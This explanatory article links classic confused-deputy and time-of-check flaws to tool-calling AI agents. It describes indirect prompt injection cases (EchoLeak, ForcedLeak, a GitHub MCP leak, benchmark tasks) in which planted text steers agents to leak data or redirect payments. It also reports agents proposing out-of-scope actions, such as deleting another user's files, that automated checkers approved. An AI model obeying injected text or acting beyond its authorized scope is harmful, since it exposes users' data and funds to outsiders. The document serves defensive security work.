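# Confused deputy and time-of-check problems in LLM agent tool chains

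## Confused deputies, reference monitors and tool-calling agents

A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its permissions by someone who lacks them. A time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw arises when a program checks a permission or a fact and relies on the answer later, after it has stopped being true. Engineers ran into both problems on the shared computers of the 1970s. Both have returned in agents built on large language models, which read text from many sources and then call functions, known as tools, to search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or make a payment.

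Both flaws undermine access decisions, in which a system allows or denies a program's request to use a resource. The principal is the person, program or agent whose permissions the decision depends on. In a confused deputy flaw, the system allows a request based on the wrong principal's permissions. In a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, the decision is correct when the system makes it, but what the system checked changes before the program uses it.

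### The compiler at Tymshare

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the incident that gave the first flaw its name. It happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler record usage counts for language features in a statistics file, (SYSX)STAT. Customers' own permissions did not let them write to files in SYSX, so the engineers gave the compiler a separate permission, the "home files license", which let a program write to files in its home directory.

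The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler called the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler held the home files license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious patches and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse only SYSX, but the programmers had written the output code before that name existed, and some people might be entitled to put files there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code was correct until the engineers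 added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The customer's authority was meant for the debugging file and the license for the statistics file, but both were always in force, and the compiler could not indicate which one a request relied on. Tymshare first added a "switch hats" system call, which let a program choose one authority before making a request. A request for (SYSX)BILL under the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the call did not obviously extend to the system's permissions over things other than files.

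Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names an object and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file from the start, and the customer would give it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. Typing the file's name would not help, because the compiler would no longer open files by name. Hardy's company built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle. Hardy also warned that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got the drawbacks of both.

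### What a proper check requires

Tymshare's operating system did check the request for the billing file. The classic standard for such checks comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel defined the threat as a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run arbitrary programs. A barrier around the machine would not stop such a user, who is already inside.

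The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamperproof, and the system must invoke it on every access. It must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases.

Anderson used a Honeywell computer of the day, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system, as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, though, the program called the operating system's supervisor, which worked on the user's behalf with that confinement switched off. The supervisor did not qualify as a reference monitor, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze,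 and several teams of testers had already broken through it.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made a design principle of the requirement that the monitor always run. They called it complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also casts doubt on saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update that result whenever someone's authority changes. Saltzer and Schroeder saw no way to do this without drawbacks for a file already in use. If the owner withdraws access, letting the current user finish may expose sensitive data, but cutting the user off immediately may badly disrupt the work.

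By this standard, the request for (SYSX)BILL was checked. It came from the customer by way of the compiler, but the operating system checked only the compiler's authority. A system can therefore mediate every access and still grant a confused deputy's request.

### Access lists, capabilities and ambient authority

A small access matrix is enough to show the mistake in the compiler story. Each row is a subject that can request access, each column is an object, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object.

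| | Customer's debugging file | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | write | none | none |
| **Compiler, under its license** | none | write | write |

A column of the access matrix, stored with its object, is an access control list. The list for (SYSX)BILL would include the compiler but not the customer. A row, stored with its subject, is a list of capabilities. The two forms are easy to mistake for equivalents because they record the same permissions.

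Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), call that equivalence a myth. Their argument depends on how a program designates, or identifies, the object of a request. Under access control lists, a program designates an object by name and the system separately checks whether the program may use it, whereas under capabilities the reference that designates the object is also the permission. They also introduced a definition of ambient authority that much later work relies on: permission that applies automatically because of who is running, without the program selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone allowed through. For example, a Unix program that opens a file by name presents no credential with the request, which simply succeeds or fails.

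While the compiler ran for a customer, the permissions in both rows of the matrix applied, giving it write access in all three columns. The customer supplied a file name, and the compiler used its license to write to that file. Under a capability rule, the customer would also have had to supply the permission, but the customer's cell for (SYSX)BILL is empty.

Narrowing the compiler's license would have solved only part of the problem. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program should run with only the permissions its job requires. The compiler's license would then have covered only (SYSX)STAT, which would have saved the billing records. But the customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT and ruined the statistics, and Hardy tells anyone proposing a fix to keep this case in mind.

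Giving a program separate permissions to choose from is also not enough. Miller and colleagues point out that the program still becomes a confused deputy if it tries each permission until one works. Capabilities also have formal limits.

### The race between checking and opening a file

A privileged program can go wrong even if it checks the permissions of the user it is acting for. Bishop and Dilger (1996) studied how this happens on Unix in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. In their standard example, a program runs with the powers of root, the Unix administrator account, and has to save data in a file belonging to the user who started it. Because root can write to any file, the program first uses one system call to check whether the user's own permissions allow writing to the file at a given path. If they do, the program makes a second call to open the file at that path for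 writing. If the path comes to refer to a different file between the two calls, the program opens that file with root's powers without having checked the user's access to it.

The weakness comes from using path names, which Unix resolves again at each call, directory by directory. Any directory along the way may have changed to point somewhere else since the last call. A file descriptor, which a program receives when it opens a file, refers directly to that file, and no other process can redirect it.

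Bishop and Dilger require two conditions for an exploitable flaw. The program must leave an interval between a check and an action that depends on it, and the environment must allow an untrusted user to change what the name refers to during that interval. For a file *f* reached through directories *d₁* to *dₙ* during an interval *I*, they express the environmental condition as

w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

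Here *w* is true if an untrusted user can alter that component's binding within the interval, and ∨ means "or", so one weak directory anywhere on the path makes the whole path vulnerable.

Bishop and Dilger also showed that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it contains a time-of-check flaw. Their prototype scanner flagged 24 suspicious intervals in version 8.6.10 of the mail program sendmail, and 5 of these held up under manual review. In the most serious one, sendmail inspected a file by name and later changed the file's permissions by name. After Bishop and Dilger reported the problem, version 8.7 fixed it by changing the permissions through the file's descriptor.

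That repair is an example of early binding, one of two classic operating-system remedies that *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies to agents. With early binding, a program obtains a stable reference to the object and uses that reference for everything afterwards. The other remedy combines the check and the use into a single operation, so no one can interfere between them. Early binding closely resembles Hardy's solution for the compiler, which used capabilities. Unix file descriptors are stable references of this kind, and Miller and colleagues rate them as nearly equivalent to capabilities.

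Early binding determines which object a program will reach, but it does not stop the object from changing. Bishop and Dilger note that when a program reads a file instead of overwriting it, an attacker need only alter the contents. On Unix, an open descriptor also normally keeps working after the owner changes the file's permissions, so it relies on a remembered access check of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

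### One step of a tool-calling agent

An agent combines a language model with a runtime, an ordinary program that supplies the model with text, reads its output and carries out the actions the model selects. Tools often run on separate servers, and agents discover and call them through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

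A user might ask an agent to pay a supplier's invoice that arrived by email. The model produces its output from the text in its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and the text of the email. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", and here the model picks a payment tool. It outputs the tool's name and arguments, in this case an account number and an amount, but nothing has happened outside the model yet.

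The runtime then handles the call. Anthropic's documentation describes the usual arrangement for its Claude models, in which the developer's application extracts the arguments from the model's response, runs the operation and sends the output back with the next request. In the invoice example, the application sends the call to a payment server, which adds a credential that somebody stored there earlier. The bank finds the credential valid and pays. The application then adds the result to the context as text, and the model begins its next step from there.

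A check could sit at any of these points, and at most of them time passes.

| Stage | A check that could sit here | What may change, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters the context | Recording or screening where the text came from | The source may change once the agent has read it |
| Model emits a tool name and arguments | Tool exposure: limiting which tools the agent can call at all | The world moves on while the model computes |
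| Runtime dispatches the call | Per-call authorization: a decision on this call with its actual arguments | Arguments or circumstances may change while a person considers a confirmation prompt |
| Server uses a stored credential | Whether this user may do this to this object | The user's permissions may have changed since someone stored the credential |
| Result returns as text | Treating the result as untrusted input | The result ages as later steps rely on it |

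The protocol leaves much of this to application developers. Its November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) says that a person "should" always be able to deny a tool call and that applications "should" show confirmation prompts. Specifications of this kind use "should" for recommendations and "must" for obligations.

This case closely parallels Tymshare's. The account number corresponds to the file name, and the stored credential to the home files license. The bank checks the credential much as Tymshare's operating system checked the license, and neither check shows who wanted the operation. Surapani and colleagues attribute the problem to a separation of roles, since the user who made the request, the actor that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties. They argue that the decision to allow a call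 should depend on whether the correct principal authorized this specific action, within the intended scope and in the current context, rather than on whether the agent holds a credential. They also argue that this decision should be made at the moment of the tool call.

The model is poorly suited to make that decision. Anderson's panel wanted a mechanism that was tamper-proof and could be tested completely. A language model is too large to test completely, and anyone who can put text in front of it might alter its output. The runtime and the tool server are ordinary code, and a small component in either could in principle meet the panel's 1972 standard.

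The delay between check and use is harder to eliminate. For agents that operate web browsers, Jiang and colleagues measure the TOCTOU window from the moment the agent captures its view of the page to the moment its action reaches the page. The model's computation in between can take seconds, sometimes longer, whereas the gap in the Unix programs was the time between two system calls. Browsers also give outside programs no standard way to freeze a page in the meantime, so browser agents cannot use the remedy of combining check and use into one operation.

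### Indirect prompt injection

Tymshare's customer had to run the compiler to misuse it, but an attacker can misuse an agent without being its user, because the agent reads content written by strangers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in that content and the agent follows them.

The broader term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption and placed instructions in data that an application was likely to retrieve. They showed the effect on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. Web pages, emails and code repositories could all carry such instructions, which, once retrieved, could influence whether and how the application called other software. They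 likened processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code. The systems they tested are long out of date, but agents now have many more tools that injected instructions could reach.

In the invoice example, the sender of the email has no permissions at the user's bank. If the model treats part of that email as an instruction to pay some other account, it emits a well-formed call, the runtime dispatches it, and the bank accepts a valid credential. No component's own checks would catch the error. Surapani and colleagues point out that something like a mailbox is both an object the agent needs permission to read and a source of text from outsiders.

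David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives a simpler example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a job applicant's CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. In SQL injection, input typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no corresponding boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can train it to prioritize instructions from the right source, mark off untrusted passages or scan for attacks. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but do not create that boundary.

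David C concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable" deputy. On this view, engineers can repair a classical confused deputy but can only reduce and contain the risk from a model, chiefly by using ordinary deterministic code to limit what the system may do. The claim rests on how current models work, and David C hedges it, writing that full mitigation may never come. The practical advice holds even if "inherently" proves too strong, because a safeguard outside the model need not depend on the model recognizing a malicious email, just as Hardy's capability solution did not depend on the compiler recognizing a malicious file name.

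One simple safeguard of this sort, which David C takes from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent that has read a stranger's email could then do only what that stranger may do. This would stop the diverted payment, but it would also stop the genuine invoice from being paid, since the supplier has no more right to the user's bank account than an attacker has. To tell the two payments apart, the system has to check the particular call, its arguments and who asked for it.

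## The missing check on each tool call

Common agent frameworks do not make that check unless a developer adds it. Once the model emits a call, a typical runtime looks up the tool's name in a table, often confirms that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool without checking anyone's permissions. The name lookup enforces tool exposure, because a tool that the developer left out of the table cannot run. The form check compares the arguments with a description called a schema, and catches errors such as a missing field or a word in place of a number.

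An attack can pass both steps, as shown by a task from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that injects instructions into the data an agent reads. The user asks a banking agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The rent is going up by 100, so the agent should change one standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. The injected instruction is to redirect a different standing order, for a Spotify subscription, to an attacker's account. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ajar* that the two calls use the same tool with different arguments. Removing the tool would stop the attack but also prevent the rent adjustment. Per-call authorization can allow the rent change and block the redirect if it has a rule about which order may change and who may receive the money.

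### Two forms of the flaw

Sometimes the party without permission is the agent's own user. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe this case with a set R of permissions, in which a pair (a, b) means that a may access b. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user starts a task that reaches a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

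In one example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user is not allowed to read the human resources database, but the agent is, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query with its own permissions, the user gets the salaries without anyone having to hide an instruction.

In the other form, the user is entitled to do what the agent does, but an outsider's text steers the agent. The user in the rent task, for example, may redirect any of their own standing orders, so the relation above does not hold. The public incidents in the next section are also of this form. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection separately. The instruction behind the action must come from an unauthenticated source, and the action must not serve the user's task. The second condition excludes harmless cases, such as a cooking agent using the temperature given on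 a recipe page. Both forms are confused deputies under the broader definition that goes back to Hardy's compiler.

Checking the salary request takes a lookup in a permission table. Checking for injection is much harder, because the system has to determine which text caused the model's action and whether the action serves the task. Siu and colleagues treat the answers as the output of ideal "oracle" functions, which real systems can only approximate. Even with perfect oracles, the source condition in their final formula would allow one of their own examples of a violation. In that example, a recipe page tells the agent to buy the ingredients with a particular stored payment method, which they say only the user should choose. The purchase still serves the task, and the formula waives the requirement for an authenticated source whenever an action serves the task.

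The security company Quarkslab produced both forms in one demonstration. Its mock medical assistant had a tool that returned the records of whichever patient number the model supplied. Logged in as one patient, the tester asked for another patient's records and received them. Quarkslab then added a sentence to the developer's standing instructions that limited the assistant to the logged-in patient. The direct request now failed, but a similar request hidden in a document still worked. The lasting fix was a few lines inside the tool that compared the requested patient number with the identity in the login session. In a shorter version, the model no longer supplied a patient number, and the tool always used the one from the session. The model was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and a newer one might well have ignored the document, but the check in the tool works whichever model is used.

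That check stopped the outsider's text only because the records belonged to someone else. It would not help in the rent task, because the user owns both standing orders.

### Is prompt injection a confused deputy problem?

Quarkslab concludes that the confused deputy problem is an authorization issue rather than an AI issue, and treats injection as only one way to exploit it. David C considers models inherently confusable and advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards.

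Quarkslab and David C mostly agree on the engineering, since both want ordinary code outside the model to limit what a call can do. They differ on how much risk is left, which depends on the task. The medical application had a complete rule that fitted on one line: patients may read their own records. The invoice example has no such rule, because the user may pay any account and new suppliers turn up all the time, so nobody can list every correct payee in advance. To check whether the user intended a given payment, a runtime has to rely largely on a model that the attacker may already have influenced, unless it also tracks where the account number came from. Quarkslab's view fits tasks whose permissions somebody can write down beforehand, but David C's seems closer to the truth for other tasks.

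### What three frameworks check by default

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits three pieces of software that developers use to build agents. LangChain, with its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are general frameworks, while the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic read pinned versions of the public source code to see whether each one runs a deterministic check on the actual argument values after the model emits a call and before the tool takes effect, and whether that check refuses the call if anything is wrong.

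| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists; the arguments usually have the right form | Any check on values. Callbacks can observe a call but give no mandatory veto, and human approval is an optional addition |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Any check on values. An unknown tool name produces an error message for the model and no security alert |
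| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list; the Stripe key covers it | Any check on the amount, customer or redirect address of one transaction |

All three therefore control which tools they expose to the agent, which the audit calls "capability gating", but none checks by default whether each call is authorized. Mellafe Zuvic does not report this as a vulnerability in the frameworks, because their documented design leaves the check to whoever builds the agent. Stripe also runs a remote server that may check more, but its internal code is not public. The gap is easy to reproduce. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal dispatch changed the payout account to one an attacker had chosen, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

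How much the gap matters depends on how often models emit such calls. In a companion sweep of 27 models, the mean rate of unauthorized attempts was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. The sandbox blocked real effects, so these are not breach rates. Individual models ranged from GPT-4o mini, which made the attempt every time, to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which never did, and some flagship models had high rates.

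Mistral Large's attempt rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459 when the injected request presented the dangerous action as a necessary step in the user's task. The rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, fell from 0.240 to 0.040 in Spanish, possibly because of how the researcher had to run it. The framing comparison used one author's single-turn scenarios. The averages for the two groups support the claim that cheap models are more exposed, but they come without confidence intervals, so "about three times more" is a loose estimate.

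### A payout account in five stages

Mellafe Zuvic also built the missing check, ScopeGate. It is ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools and compares each call with a policy the operator wrote beforehand. In the payout example, a compromised model issues a call to send a merchant's payouts to the attacker's account. The policy lists only one verified account, which belongs to the merchant. ScopeGate checks the call as follows.

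1. **Scope.** The policy must mention the tool. It does mention the payout tool, so the call continues.
2. **Authorization.** Every restricted argument must have a value from its list. The attacker's account is not on the list, so ScopeGate denies the call here and the tool never runs.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a limit. A change of payout account has no amount, so this stage would not apply even to a permitted change.
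4. **Idempotency.** A tool with lasting effects may require a key that identifies the request, so that a repeated call does not take effect twice. The key has to come from trusted context outside the model.
5. **Default deny.** A call runs only if it has passed every stage that applies, and an error in the check itself counts as a refusal.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attack variants. In a second test, another model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate control test.

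The prepared variants had exposed an error in an earlier prototype, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. NaN, the value that programs use for "not a number", is not greater than anything, so it passed. The repaired check accepts only finite amounts within the range. A small piece of code can have bugs too, but engineers can find and fix them in a way that they cannot with a model, which is why Anderson's panel wanted its monitor small.

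The zero for the payout account is nearly true by definition, since a list with one entry refuses everything else. The hard part is maintaining the list, because a merchant who really changes banks will be refused until the operator edits it. Ten benign calls are too few to give a good estimate of how often ordinary work would be refused this way. An unwanted refund also passes if its destination is on the list and its amount is below the ceiling. The policy also has to stay fixed for the whole conversation. This stops an attacker from altering it midway, but a permission the operator withdraws could remain in force until the conversation ends. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about remembered checks for the same reason.

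### Who writes the rules

Writing such a policy by hand for every tool and task takes a lot of work, but two systems automate it. MiniScope derives the rules from what services have already published, while Progent has a language model write them.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from OAuth, a protocol by which users let an application into their accounts without handing over a password. Each service defines OAuth "scopes", and each scope permits a set of operations, such as reading calendar events. MiniScope ranks one scope above another if it permits everything the other does and more. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers it:

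minimize Σ cost(v) · x(v), with at least one sufficient scope chosen for every planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the set includes scope v and 0 otherwise, and the cost depends on how many operations the scope permits. The user then refuses the resulting set or approves it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and blocks any call outside the approved scopes.

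Finding the minimal set of scopes is not trivial, because several scopes often permit the same operation, as they do for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. When Zhu and colleagues had language models choose scopes instead, proprietary models found the minimal set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. They also ran their solver on the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more scopes than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only functions but requested permission to modify and delete messages.

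What counts as "minimal" here depends partly on the cost function. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Counting operations gives reading a message the same weight as deleting one, although developers can substitute a different cost function.

MiniScope adds only 1–6% to the computing time of an unprotected agent. Its confirmation requests are a larger burden on the user. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Zhu and colleagues kept the permissions coarse because they feared that users asked more detailed questions would approve everything without reading. As a result, MiniScope does not stop a different call within an approved scope, or the same call with different arguments, so it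 would not distinguish the two standing orders in the rent task.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put the arguments into the rules. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy, which might allow a Slack message only to one named recipient. Ordinary code then blocks every call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model proposes revisions, and Progent gives each one to an SMT solver, a program that decides questions about logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, the solver checks whether the proposed policy P′ satisfies

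A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

If it does, the revision only narrows the policy and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise it would allow something new, and needs approval.

Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The list turns out to require reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's Slack account. Granting permission for either action is an expansion. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, limiting the posts to that recipient is a narrowing. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if that instruction leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver will classify the proposal as another expansion.

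Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A simpler defense, in which a model chose the permitted tools by name before the task began, let more attacks through and blocked more useful work. Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as text that persuades an agent to prefer one legitimate hotel over another.

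Only 6% of Progent's policy revisions on AgentDojo needed approval. That figure isn't comparable to MiniScope's 18–60%, which is how often simulated users had to confirm something. The two systems do differ in what must be trusted, since Progent makes finer distinctions but relies on a model to get them right, whereas MiniScope takes its rules from documentation that an attacker's email cannot alter.

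A low attack rate also does not show that a policy is tight, because the agent may never have proposed a dangerous call that the policy would have allowed. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested five defenses, including Progent, on calls that AgentDojo's 97 legitimate tasks did not need. They weighted each call by its potential harm, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or funds, and measured the weighted share that each defense allowed. The scores varied widely, and tightness and usefulness evidently do not trade off at a fixed rate. Two defenses scored within 0.009 of each other, but the slightly tighter one completed 37 percentage points more of the tasks.

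### When a model writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic objects to designs like Progent because, if the model sets its own limits, the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the limits, making the check circular. ScopeGate's rules therefore bar any policy element derived from a model's output, even one drafted long before the agent runs.

Progent partly addresses this problem. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. Without later revisions, this policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. The model does read untrusted text when it revises the policy, but the solver compares only the policies, so instructions in an email cannot change how it compares them. The solver cannot judge whether an expansion is justified, so someone must still distinguish the new permissions needed for Alice's to-do list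 from those needed for the stranger's injection.

In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore contributed nothing to the 1.0%, which measures how seldom the policy-writing model was fooled. Three kinds of attack on the policy revisions raised that figure only slightly, and careful human review reduced it to zero.

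Other results are more mixed. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tested an agent against an attacker that kept revising its injected text. Under ideal policies, no attack succeeded in any of four groups of tasks. When a language model selected the policies, attacks succeeded in around 10% of banking scenarios and in none of the other three groups. The system fixes its policy before the injection arrives, so the policy was probably too loose from the start, not rewritten by the attacker. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found the opposite failure in a defense that learns rules from past attacks. An attack could make the defense refuse legitimate requests, but direct attempts to weaken its protection failed.

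Progent's answer also assumes that the user's request contains no injection. Zhu and colleagues do not assume this, because people paste text from web pages and emails into their requests. An injection in the pasted text would reach the model while it was writing the first policy, when the solver has no earlier policy to compare that one with. Surapani and colleagues warn of the same danger for systems that derive permissions from a prompt.

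Corruption may not be the main problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied the automatic approval modes of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, in which a second model decides whether the agent's proposed action may run. On development and operations tasks with no attacker, these checkers approved 54–93% of the actions that went beyond what the benchmark permitted. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, the agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the checker approved. Of 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Stronger checking models did not reliably help.

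Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files. With the rule added, the checkers wrongly approved 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92% for the same actions under the original requests. They also refused fewer legitimate actions. The added sentences stated the same rules that determined the correct answers, so these figures measure how well a model applies a complete rule, and real users would probably leave things out. When the agents repeated the tasks from the beginning with the added sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

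## Public cases of attacker text steering privileged tools

Security researchers have also successfully used attacks of this kind against commercial products. In the best-known cases of 2025, they attacked their own accounts and test systems, then published the results. These demonstrations prove that the attacks were possible, but not whether anyone ever suffered one. The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance certainly did harm, but it is much less clear that it involved a confused deputy.

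### Leaks through links: Copilot and Agentforce

Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on a company's email and documents to answer employees' questions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, searching for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the model's context. Those passages can include email from outside the company. In the EchoLeak attack, an outsider supplied the text in a single email and needed no account at the company.

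The attack used the employee's permissions, through the services that Copilot could search on the employee's behalf. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that any data in Copilot's context could have leaked without the user doing anything in particular, which researchers call a "zero-click" flaw.

Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded two of Copilot's existing safeguards, Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a measure that redacted links. Redacting links matters because a request to a web address can carry data to whoever runs that address. A classifier only estimates whether text looks malicious, so some attacks will always get through. Redaction can be a fixed rule in ordinary code, but it has to cover every form a link can take, much as Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access. Copilot lacked a dependable check, outside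 the model, that kept a stranger's text from determining where the employee's data went.

Aim Labs found the EchoLeak flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that customers did not need to take any action and that nobody had exploited the flaw, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration. How much the patch protects against later attacks depends on what it checks. If it only closed this one route for data to leave, Copilot would still be mixing strangers' text with private files. The dates and severity score don't show whether Microsoft went further.

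Another demonstration involved ForcedLeak, a similar flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents. An attacker could submit text through Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns forms filled in on a company's public website into sales leads. The agent had permission to read the company's customer records and could have leaked sensitive data from them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Noma Security discovered the flaw and told Salesforce about it on July 28, 2025.

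The missing check in this case was on the destination. Salesforce Ben dates the main repair to September 8, when Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce also re-secured an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Expired domains create a time-of-check problem for any list of trusted addresses. A domain's owner may be trustworthy when the address is added, but if the registration later lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and the address will still pass the check. The path names that Bishop and Dilger studied had the same weakness.

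The address list works even if the model fails to recognize malicious text, but it only limits which outside addresses can receive data. A web form could still carry instructions to the agent. If the agent is allowed to edit customer records, the list would not stop an injected edit, because the edit would send nothing to an outside address.

Noma's Alon Tron, quoted in Dataconomy, considered the patches effective but said it was hard to get the AI to understand what is malicious in a prompt. Tron said Salesforce was working on the root cause and on more robust prompt filtering. If David C is right that models are inherently confusable, the address list will remain the more dependable part of the fix.

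### Leaks into places the attacker can read: GitHub and Supabase

An agent can also leak data by writing it somewhere the attacker can already look, without contacting an unfamiliar address. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this on GitHub, where developers keep code in public and private repositories. The researchers connected an agent to a demonstration account through GitHub's official MCP server. The attacker put text in an issue, a bug report that anyone can file on a public repository. The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues.

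The agent used the owner's permissions to read private repositories and copy details into a pull request on the public repository. The details included the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The agent ran on Claude 4 Opus, a leading model at the time. Invariant reports that many off-the-shelf injection detectors also missed the attack. Unlike in some earlier MCP cases, nobody had tampered with the tools.

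GitHub's server applied permissions correctly, since the owner may read the private repositories and open a pull request on the public one. Nothing checked the two calls together. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks users by default to confirm each call, and a careful user might have wondered why a question about public bug reports required access to a private repository. But Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

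Invariant's main proposal is a rule in the agent system that limits each session to one repository. Ordinary code compares the owner and repository name in each call with those in earlier calls and refuses any call that differs. The first call determines which repository is allowed, so nobody has to list the permitted repositories beforehand. The rule would also block legitimate work across two repositories, such as copying a bug fix from one to the other. The published example covers only repository actions, so an agent with an email tool could still send out the contents of the repository it was using.

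Invariant, which offers software for enforcing such rules, says GitHub alone cannot solve the problem by patching its server. That seems slightly too strong, because the server receives the same owner and repository names and could in principle apply the same rule. But the server could not follow data that the agent takes from GitHub to another company's tool, which is the better reason for putting the check in the agent system.

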